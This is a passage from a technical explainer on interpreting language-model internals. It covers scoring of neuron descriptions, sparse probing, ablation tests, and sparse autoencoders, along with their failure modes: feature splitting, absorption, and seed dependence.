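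The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions, but only 50% of the strings they fired on fitted. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired neurons and descriptions. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors may involve activations too weak to matter much. Others may come from vague descriptions. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which can be hard to apply when deciding, for example, which foods are "related to" pizza.

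A description that is too broad can still get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator will wrongly predict activation whenever "2001" appears. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", five random passages will include it only about 0.5% of the time, and the passages chosen for strong activations won't reveal the mistake either.

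Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested this weakness more generally. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and added an equal number of wrong ones at random, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good measure should then give a lower score. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when computed over an ordinary sample, but for only 60% when computed over a top-and-random sample. F1 also passed this test, as well as the opposite one, in which half of the correct labels were missing. The share of top activations that fit the description, which is roughly what a person judges when reading them, never detected descriptions that were too broad.

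### Sparse probing

The tests so far start with a neuron and look for a concept. Probing starts with a concept. A researcher labels tokens according to whether the concept is present, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

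$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} c_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, $a_j$ are their activations, $c_j$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a probability. The difficult part is choosing $S$. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion possible sets of three. The researchers first discarded neurons whose average activation hardly depended on the label. For small $k$ they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set, and for larger $k$ they repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients.

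With $k = 1$, the probe uses one neuron and a threshold. If the probe predicts the labels well on new examples, that neuron's activation is enough to detect the concept in similar data. The neuron may still respond to other things that the data don't contain.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they looked for neurons that fired on two-word terms such as "social security" but not when either word appeared without the other. They found many that did this almost perfectly on the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

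The researchers regard this as superposition in a real language model. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Linsefors's argument that the noise from sharing neurons outweighs the benefit, because that argument depends on many circuits being active at once. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so phrase detectors can share neurons with relatively little interference.

The middle layers contained neurons that seemed monosemantic, responding to broad contexts such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't prove such neurons have only one meaning, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, which could count as an exception or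 as part of the same concept.

Probing data can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the non-title tokens to affect the score.

A probe that needs several neurons does not establish superposition, because each neuron may still have one clear meaning. For example, a model might have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe for living female soccer players would need all three.

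### Checking what a neuron does

Even a perfect account of when a neuron fires doesn't explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on punctuation at the ends of sentences, and used their output vectors to calculate how they affect the probability of each possible next token. The neurons raised the probability of most capitalised tokens and lowered that of most lowercase ones, which supports the first explanation for those neurons.

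A unit can get a high score based on its firing even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated scores for sparse autoencoder units were often similar whether the underlying transformer was trained or had random weights.

The most direct check is ablation, in which researchers set the neuron to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. Together with the firing evidence, this is good evidence that the neurons help to process French, though each one matters little in the largest model.

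Bills and colleagues also used an intervention to check descriptions. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They then compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with simulated activations}}{\text{change with the average activation}}$$

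If the changes are 0.004 and 0.010, the score is 0.6. Because this score takes a lot of compute, the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the description predicts the activations well enough to preserve the neuron's effect, not what that effect is. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a score for descriptions of the effect itself, which can explain some units that firing-based scores miss.

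Huang and colleagues used a stricter test. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model predicts 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar swaps on groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, using tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, these groups changed the answer about as often as random groups of the same size. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the concept did much better. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

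This is strong evidence against using the 2023 descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the neurons have no role in the concept. If a neuron fires equally on every year, swapping its activations between 2000 and 2023 changes nothing, even if later layers use it to detect that a year is present. Ablating the neuron could reveal such a role.

### One neuron under each test

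Suppose a neuron fires on the names of days, but only when they are deadlines, as in "due Monday". In a million tokens, 1,000 are names of days, and 200 of these are deadlines. The neuron fires on 190 of the deadlines and on ten other tokens, such as "tomorrow" in "due tomorrow". As a detector of days of the week, it has a precision of 95%, because 190 of the 200 tokens it fires on are names of days, and a recall of 19%, because it fires on only 190 of the 1,000 names of days. For simplicity, its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the simulator follows each description exactly.

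| Test | "Days of the week" | "Days of the week as deadlines" |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 passages that fit | about 19 | about 19 |
| Correlation, five top and five random passages | usually 0.9 to 1 | usually 0.9 to 1 |
| Correlation, all the text | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 19% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The first two tests can't distinguish between the descriptions. A set of five random 50-token passages contains no name of a day about 78% of the time, so usually nothing in it contradicts the broader description. Huang and colleagues' firing test would expose the problem, as long as most of the sentences written for it were not about deadlines.

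A probe for days of the week with $k = 1$ would probably not select this neuron if another fired on all seven days. If the probe did select it, its high precision and low recall would suggest that it represents a narrower concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example while probing for verbs, a neuron that fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

The measured effect of a neuron also depends on how researchers describe it. Suppose that ablating the deadline neuron raises the loss on the next token by 0.1 whenever it would have fired. The average increase is 0.095 over deadlines but only 0.019 over all names of days, which a researcher might dismiss as too small to matter. Swapping the neuron's activation between "The day after Monday is" and "The day after Friday is" would have no effect, because neither day is a deadline and the neuron is off in both.

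## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into simpler units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. They then label and test its hidden units, called latents, instead of the model's neurons. A model may spread one feature over many neurons, as in superposition, and a single latent can respond to the whole pattern.

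### From activations to latents

The method has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one place, such as the neurons of one MLP layer. Each token gives one vector, $x$.
2. Compute a score for each latent from a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. There are usually many more latents than numbers in $x$.
3. Set most of the scores to zero. What remains are the latents' activations, $f$.
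4. Use $f$ to compute a reconstruction of the original vector, $\hat x$.
5. Adjust the weights so that $\hat x$ gets closer to $x$ while few latents are active.

Bricken and colleagues used the following version:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ and the bias $b_e$ produce the scores. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is one latent's dictionary vector. The reconstruction is a fixed vector $b_d$ plus the dictionary vectors of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

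The second term of the loss is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The dictionary vectors must all have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every activation and double every dictionary vector, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

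Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a top-k activation instead:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d)), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$$

The researchers choose $k$, so they set the number of active latents directly.

Mathematicians have stronger algorithms than autoencoders for finding sparse combinations of vectors. Bricken and colleagues tried several, but worried that such an algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. An autoencoder's encoder is a single layer much like an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the model's.

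### One token through a small dictionary

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, and an autoencoder has three latents, one each for legal text, recipes and chess. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder weights equal the dictionary vectors and all biases are zero. On a token in a recipe, the neurons' activations are −3 and 4.

| Latent | Dictionary vector | Score | Activation | Adds to the reconstruction |
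|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (1, 0) | −3 | 0 | nothing |
| Recipes | (−0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | (−3, 4) |
| Chess | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | 0 | nothing |

The recipe latent's score, for example, is (−0.6)(−3) + (0.8)(4) = 5. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty, $5\lambda$. A top-k autoencoder with $k=1$ would give the same activations. The first neuron is negative for both recipes and chess, so its negative activations would look polysemantic, while each latent has one meaning.

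Now suppose the token comes from a lawsuit over a recipe, and the legal feature is also present with a strength of 2. The neurons' activations become (−1, 4), and the three scores are −1, 3.8 and −2.6. Only the recipe latent is active, and the reconstruction is (−2.28, 3.04). The autoencoder misses the legal feature because the recipe vector points partly away from the legal vector. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves room for directions that interfere much less. Training also helps. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar dictionary vectors had encoder weights that tilted away from each other, which made the latents easier to tell apart.

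### Shrinkage, fixed k and dead latents

The L1 penalty makes activations too small. If $\lambda = 1$, the exact reconstruction of the recipe token has a loss of 5. Lowering the activation to 4.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a total of 4.75. More generally, when one latent is active and the feature's true strength is $a$, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. This is called shrinkage. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears altogether.

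*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several remedies. A gated autoencoder uses one set of weights to decide which latents are active and another to decide how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first decision. Another remedy, JumpReLU, outputs zero for values below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

Top-k autoencoders avoid shrinkage, but they use the same number of latents for a full stop as for a word that carries much more meaning. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, using artificial data with 128 known features in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs contained three features and half contained 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, where 1 means the same direction. The autoencoder recovered 98.4%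 of the features with $k=20$ but only 24.2% with $k=30$, and nobody knows the right $k$ for a real language model.

Both versions can also produce dead latents, which never activate. These latents add nothing to any reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't change their weights. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues had earlier restarted dead latents at four points during training, pointing them at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

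### Latents and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders on about 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns the autoencoder with 4,096 latents. They left out the 168 latents that were dead and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

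One of the researchers then rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rating used examples from across the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The rubric gave points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (up to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (up to 5)
- how well the output tokens that the unit made more likely fitted it (up to 3, with a possible extra point if the tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects)
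- how specific the interpretation was (up to 3).

The maximum score was 14, because a unit with a perfect score for its outputs could not receive the extra point. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater scoring 162 units.

An automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used it to judge whether a given token was one that the unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

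The researchers studied one latent, for Arabic script, in detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The latent misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" (equivalent to "the"), but a different Arabic latent fires there. Across 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with a simple measure of whether the text was in Arabic script.

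The latent also affects the output as its label suggests. Subtracting its contribution from the neurons' activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses, because the autoencoder was trained without the model's outputs.

No single neuron responds to Arabic as the latent does. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in one example. The latent's dictionary vector gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activation to the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start, its autoencoder had an Arabic latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original latent.

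They chose this latent partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, so it isn't typical in that respect. But Neel Nanda, who repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, also found that few latents corresponded to single neurons. A single neuron accounted well for about 4% of the dictionary vectors, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4%, and the other 92% were spread over many neurons.

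The autoencoder might have found patterns in the text rather than in the model. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file", and they couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues later found that automated scores are often similar for trained and random models, which suggests that such scores would have missed this difference.

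### Larger models

Within a year, researchers were applying the method to much larger models. In 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 12 million of them stayed active. OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on its open model Gemma 2, and another group trained them on Llama 3.1, so that outside researchers could study latents in models they could run themselves.

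How much a reconstruction seems to leave out depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 98.2% of the model's performance compared with setting those activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. GPT-4 with the reconstruction performed only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

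Bricken and colleagues reported that their dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the loss. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better latents either. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could have one for every possible direction and reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, as Gao and colleagues point out, but it would explain nothing despite being perfectly sparse.

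### How well latents separate concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used labelled text to compare latents with a model's own units. They call these units neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, not MLP neurons. There is little reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning, so they are a weaker baseline than MLP neurons would be.

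Their score measures how well a unit's activation distinguishes between $k$ concepts, such as four news topics. For each concept $i$, let $p_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activation on text about that concept, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is a scaled form of the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the activation has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all.

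The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama. The table gives the average score over all units. The number after "active" is the average number of latents active at once.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma coordinates | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
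| Gemma, 16,000 latents, 285 active | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents, 116 active | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, 65,000 latents, 93 active | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek coordinates | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Latents scored higher on every dataset. Between autoencoders of the same size, the sparser one also scored higher, which supports the idea that activation sparsity helps.

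However, the score does not quite measure monosemanticity. A unit with an activation of 1 on sport, 2 on business, 3 on science and 4 on world news would score 1, although it responds to all four topics. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic because its activation reveals the topic. They also give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A unit that fires on only a few texts can meet this condition by chance, so the rule may favour sparse units.

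By a simpler measure, some latents still responded to several concepts. For each of four parts of speech, the researchers listed the 80 coordinates with the highest average activation, then did the same for the latents in the 16,000-latent autoencoder. About 38% of the listed coordinates appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed latents.

### Suppressing a concept

If latents separate concepts better, turning down the right latents should remove a concept with less damage to other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues compared several methods of stopping language models from recognising one concept, such as sport, and measured how much accuracy fell for that concept and for the others.

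Full masking zeroes the units with the highest average activation for the concept. The researchers' own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each activation according to how likely it is that the activation came from the concept. If a unit's activation is 6 and values like this come from sport 60% of the time, APP reduces it to 2.4. It leaves values far from the unit's usual range for sport unchanged.

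The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for Gemma's coordinates and for the autoencoder with 65,000 latents and 93 active.

| Concepts | Method | Coordinates: target | Coordinates: others | Latents: target | Latents: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | APP | 36 | 1 | 62 | 2 |
| News topics | Full masking | 28 | 19 | 67 | 7 |
| Parts of speech | APP | 28 | 5 | 58 | 28 |
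| Parts of speech | Full masking | 71 | 59 | 68 | 68 |

On news topics, APP worked much better with latents than with coordinates. On parts of speech, using latents removed more of the target but also did far more damage to the other parts of speech. The paper's score is the fall on the target minus the fall on the others, and it is still higher for latents, at 30 points against 22. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid side effects might prefer the coordinates.

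Full masking of latents made the model equally bad at every part of speech. On news topics, it lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer by 0.43 for both the target topic and the others, so it was less selective than it looks. Across all Gemma settings, APP did better with latents than with coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons, while full masking did so in only 19. Evidently, even units that separate concepts well can't be switched off entirely without affecting other concepts.

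Suppressing a news topic with APP also made both models worse at predicting text in general, as measured by a rise in perplexity. In Gemma, perplexity rose by 0.39 with coordinates and 0.23 with latents. In DeepSeek, it rose by 0.18 with coordinates and 4.24 with latents. Part of the 4.24 increase may come from errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction rather than from the suppression itself.

### Matching a latent's firing rate to its feature

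The L1 penalty and top-k both limit how many latents are active on a token. Chen and colleagues instead control how many tokens each latent is active on. They reason that a latent that perfectly represents one feature should fire exactly as often as that feature occurs.

A latent learns from the inputs it fires on, so it has trouble learning a feature if it fires much more often than the feature appears. If the feature is in 1% of inputs and the latent fires on 50%, at most one in 50 of the inputs it learns from contains the feature. If the latent fires on only 2%, up to half of those inputs can contain it. A latent that fires on almost no inputs gets too little training to learn anything.

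The researchers tested this on artificial data in which every feature was equally common. They held the latents at a chosen firing rate and counted how many features the autoencoder recovered. Recovery was high only when the firing rate fell within a certain band, an effect they call neuron resonance (their "neurons" are latents). For a feature that occurs with frequency $q$ in data with $d$ dimensions, their theory puts the firing rate $p$ in the range

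$$q \lesssim p \lesssim \min(\sqrt{q},\; d\,q)$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For example, if each input contains three of 65,536 features, $q$ is about 0.005%. With 20 dimensions, the upper limit is about 0.09%, and with 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.7%. A latent therefore doesn't need to match its feature exactly, but it has less leeway when many features share few dimensions.

Chen and colleagues expect real language models to be in the narrow regime, which in their theory begins when the number of features exceeds roughly the square of the number of dimensions. One model they studied has activations with 1,536 dimensions, so it would need more than about 2.4 million features to be in this regime. No one knows whether it has that many.

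Since nobody knows how common a model's features are, their training algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, covers a range of frequencies. It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, with target firing rates spaced from 10% down to 0.01%. The loss contains only the reconstruction error. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights except each latent's bias, which the algorithm changes every 50 steps or so:

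- If a latent fires more often than its target, its bias falls by 1% of its highest recent score. A latent with a target of 5% that fires on 8% of inputs, with a highest score of 0.5, has its bias lowered by 0.005.
- If a latent almost never fires, its bias rises by 1% of the average highest score in its group.
- Otherwise the bias stays the same.

The target is thus a ceiling. A latent in the 10% group that fires on 2% of inputs can stay there.

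On the artificial data that mixed three-feature and 20-feature inputs, this method recovered every feature. It still needs a sensible range of targets, since it recovered only 3.9% of the features with a badly chosen range.

The researchers also proved that a simplified version, with one group, recovers every feature with high probability. The proof assumes random feature directions and features of equal strength. It also requires at least about $n\,p^{-s}$ latents, where $n$ is the number of features, $p$ is the firing rate, and $s$ is the number of features in each input. With three features per input and a firing rate of 1%, that is a million latents for every feature. The experiments succeeded with far fewer, so the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary. Still, the proof doesn't cover autoencoders of a practical size.

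Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations about as well as top-k at the same sparsity, and better than L1. It was only slightly more consistent than top-k across training runs with different random seeds.

In a comparison of seven kinds of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, Group Bias Adaptation had the best reconstruction and the most live latents, 97%. All seven scored between 0.956 and 0.959 on a test of finding a known concept with a few latents. On a test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected, Group Bias Adaptation scored 0.184, behind three of the others, the best of which scored 0.312.

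## Where sparse autoencoder units fail to match concepts

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct vectors accurately from few active latents, and its loss doesn't measure whether those latents match concepts. Giving each concept its own latent often gives the lowest loss, but not always, and some of the exceptions follow directly from how the loss is defined.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on a one-layer model. The autoencoder with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

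A small example shows why this happens. Suppose the vector for a base64 token is the sum of a shared base64 part and a part for either letters or digits. All the parts have length one and are at right angles to each other, and letters and digits are equally common. A single latent can then capture at most 75% of the squared length of these vectors, and only if its dictionary vector includes some of both the letter and digit parts.

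Two latents, one for base64 letters and one for base64 digits, reconstruct every token exactly with one latent active at a time. Three latents, one each for base64, letters and digits, also reconstruct every token exactly, but two are active on each token. Ignoring shrinkage, the L1 penalty per token is $\sqrt{2}\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ for the two-latent solution and $2\lambda$ for the three-latent one. The penalty therefore favors the two-latent solution even when the autoencoder has room for a general base64 latent.

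Splitting a concept across several latents is harmless, or even useful, if you want to know what distinctions a model makes, but it makes detecting a concept such as base64 harder because you have to find all the latents. To count them, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, uses sparse probes that read one latent, then two, and so on. Each additional latent counts as part of the concept if it raises F1 by more than a threshold, which is 0.03 in the version *Tree SAE* (2026) uses. With that threshold, if F1 is 0.70 with one latent, 0.80 with two and 0.81 with three, the concept is split across two latents.

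### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent still tracks a general concept but fails to fire on some instances of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. One latent seemed to fire on words beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short". A different latent fired on "short" and carried the model's information about that word's first letter.

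To see why training favours this, let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation vector is $s + t$ for "short" and, to keep things simple, just $s$ for other words that start with S. The autoencoder has two latents.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vectors | $s$ and $t$ | $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ |
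| Active on other S words | S latent, at 1 | S latent, at 1 |
| Active on "short" | both latents, at 1 | "short" latent only, at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. The encoder can also implement it easily. If the S latent's encoder weights are $s - t$, its score is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". A top-k autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

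Combining two features in one latent works only when one feature implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can also add the "starts with S" direction without ever being wrong. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India, which implies Asia. An autoencoder may learn one latent for India and another for "Asia except India". But legal text and recipes often occur without each other, so a combined latent would be right only when both were present.

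Someone who read the S latent's strongest activations would find only words beginning with S and would reasonably label it "starts with S". The label's precision may be close to perfect, but its recall is lower, and the reader can't tell from the label which words are missing, because that depends on which words happened to get latents of their own. Interventions also go wrong, because ablating the S latent would leave the first letter of "short" intact, while ablating the "short" latent would remove its first letter along with the word.

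To measure absorption, researchers train a linear probe for the letter on the model's activations. They look for tokens on which the probe is right but the main latents for the letter don't fully represent it, then check whether another latent supplies the missing part along the probe's direction. In the example above, the "short" latent contributes $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$, which is the entire S component. Chanin and colleagues originally used ablation for this last step. *SAEBench* measures the contribution directly, which gives more consistent results across layers.

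Chanin and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma 2. The F1 of first-letter latents varied widely, and no autoencoder matched the linear probe. The cleanest first-letter latents came from autoencoders with between 25 and 100 latents active per token. Tuning the sparsity and size reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. First letters may be an unusually hard case, because every word has one, so any latent for a specific word could absorb the first-letter feature. But many ordinary concepts also form hierarchies, so absorption may affect them too.

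### Nested dictionaries and what they cost

Since the loss rewards absorption, one remedy is to change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and make the autoencoder reconstruct each vector several times, using only the first few latents, then a larger group that includes those, and finally all of them. Leaving out the sparsity rule, the loss is

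$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $M$ is the list of group sizes. The early latents have to do a passable job without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features.

In the "short" example, suppose the first group contains only the S latent and the second contains both latents. With separate latents, the first group reconstructs $s$ but misses $t$, so its squared error is 1. With absorption, the S latent does not fire on "short", so the first group's squared error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs "short" exactly in both cases. Adding the L1 penalty gives totals of $1 + 2\lambda$ for separate latents and $2 + 1.41\lambda$ for absorption, so separate latents have a lower total loss when $\lambda$ is below about 1.7.

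Representing "short" now takes two active latents instead of one, so at a fixed number of active latents the autoencoder has fewer left for everything else. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka autoencoders do slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction but substantially better at separating concepts, and that this advantage grows with dictionary size. For someone who wants readable latents, the better separation seems worth the slightly worse reconstruction.

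The protection is also partial, because it works only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific one. Within a group, the old incentive remains, and researchers have to choose the group sizes without knowing how the model's concepts are arranged.

When an autoencoder is too narrow to hold a set of correlated features, it mixes parts of some into the latents for others, an effect Chanin and colleagues named in *Feature Hedging* (2025). The single base64 latent, for example, leaned towards letters and digits because it also had to represent them. The first group of a Matryoshka autoencoder is also a small dictionary, so using this design to reduce absorption can increase hedging.

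Newer designs build in more structure. *Tree SAE* learns which latents are parents of others. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets a unit cover a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. Both papers still test for absorption with first letters, although the second also tests families of concepts.

### Different runs find different latents

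Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different features, which would be unexpected if they recovered the features the model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

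The pattern held in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of autoencoder. Top-k autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity, although top-k was by then the more advanced method.

Splitting and absorption suggest one reason why two autoencoders trained from different starting weights can learn different latents. There are far more words beginning with S than latents available to represent them, and many ways to choose which words get their own. If two choices give nearly the same loss, the starting weights may determine which one the autoencoder learns. If so, a latent with no match in the other autoencoder may still describe a real pattern that the other has divided up differently.

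Some latents do recur reliably, such as the Arabic one that Bricken and colleagues studied. But Arabic script is common and easy to distinguish from other text, and rarer or vaguer features may recur less reliably. A concept's absence from one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete or universal list of the model's features.

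Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They define a canonical set of units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness and indivisibility separately.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a small autoencoder's dictionary is complete by inserting latents from a larger autoencoder into it. Some of these latents could replace a similar latent that was already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete because it lacked the information they carried.

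Using the largest dictionary available does not solve the problem, because its latents can be divided further. Researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of the first, and it often split them into meaningful parts. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The absorbed "short" latent above is also divisible, since its vector is the sum of a vector for a word and a vector for a letter.

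I think it would be a mistake to read this as showing that models have no basic features.

The experiments show that no single autoencoder dictionary can be treated as the definitive list of a model's concepts. They tested only autoencoders, though, and another method might find units that don't depend on dictionary size.

### Readable latents from random transformers

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high interpretability score shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained top-k autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the stream had dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

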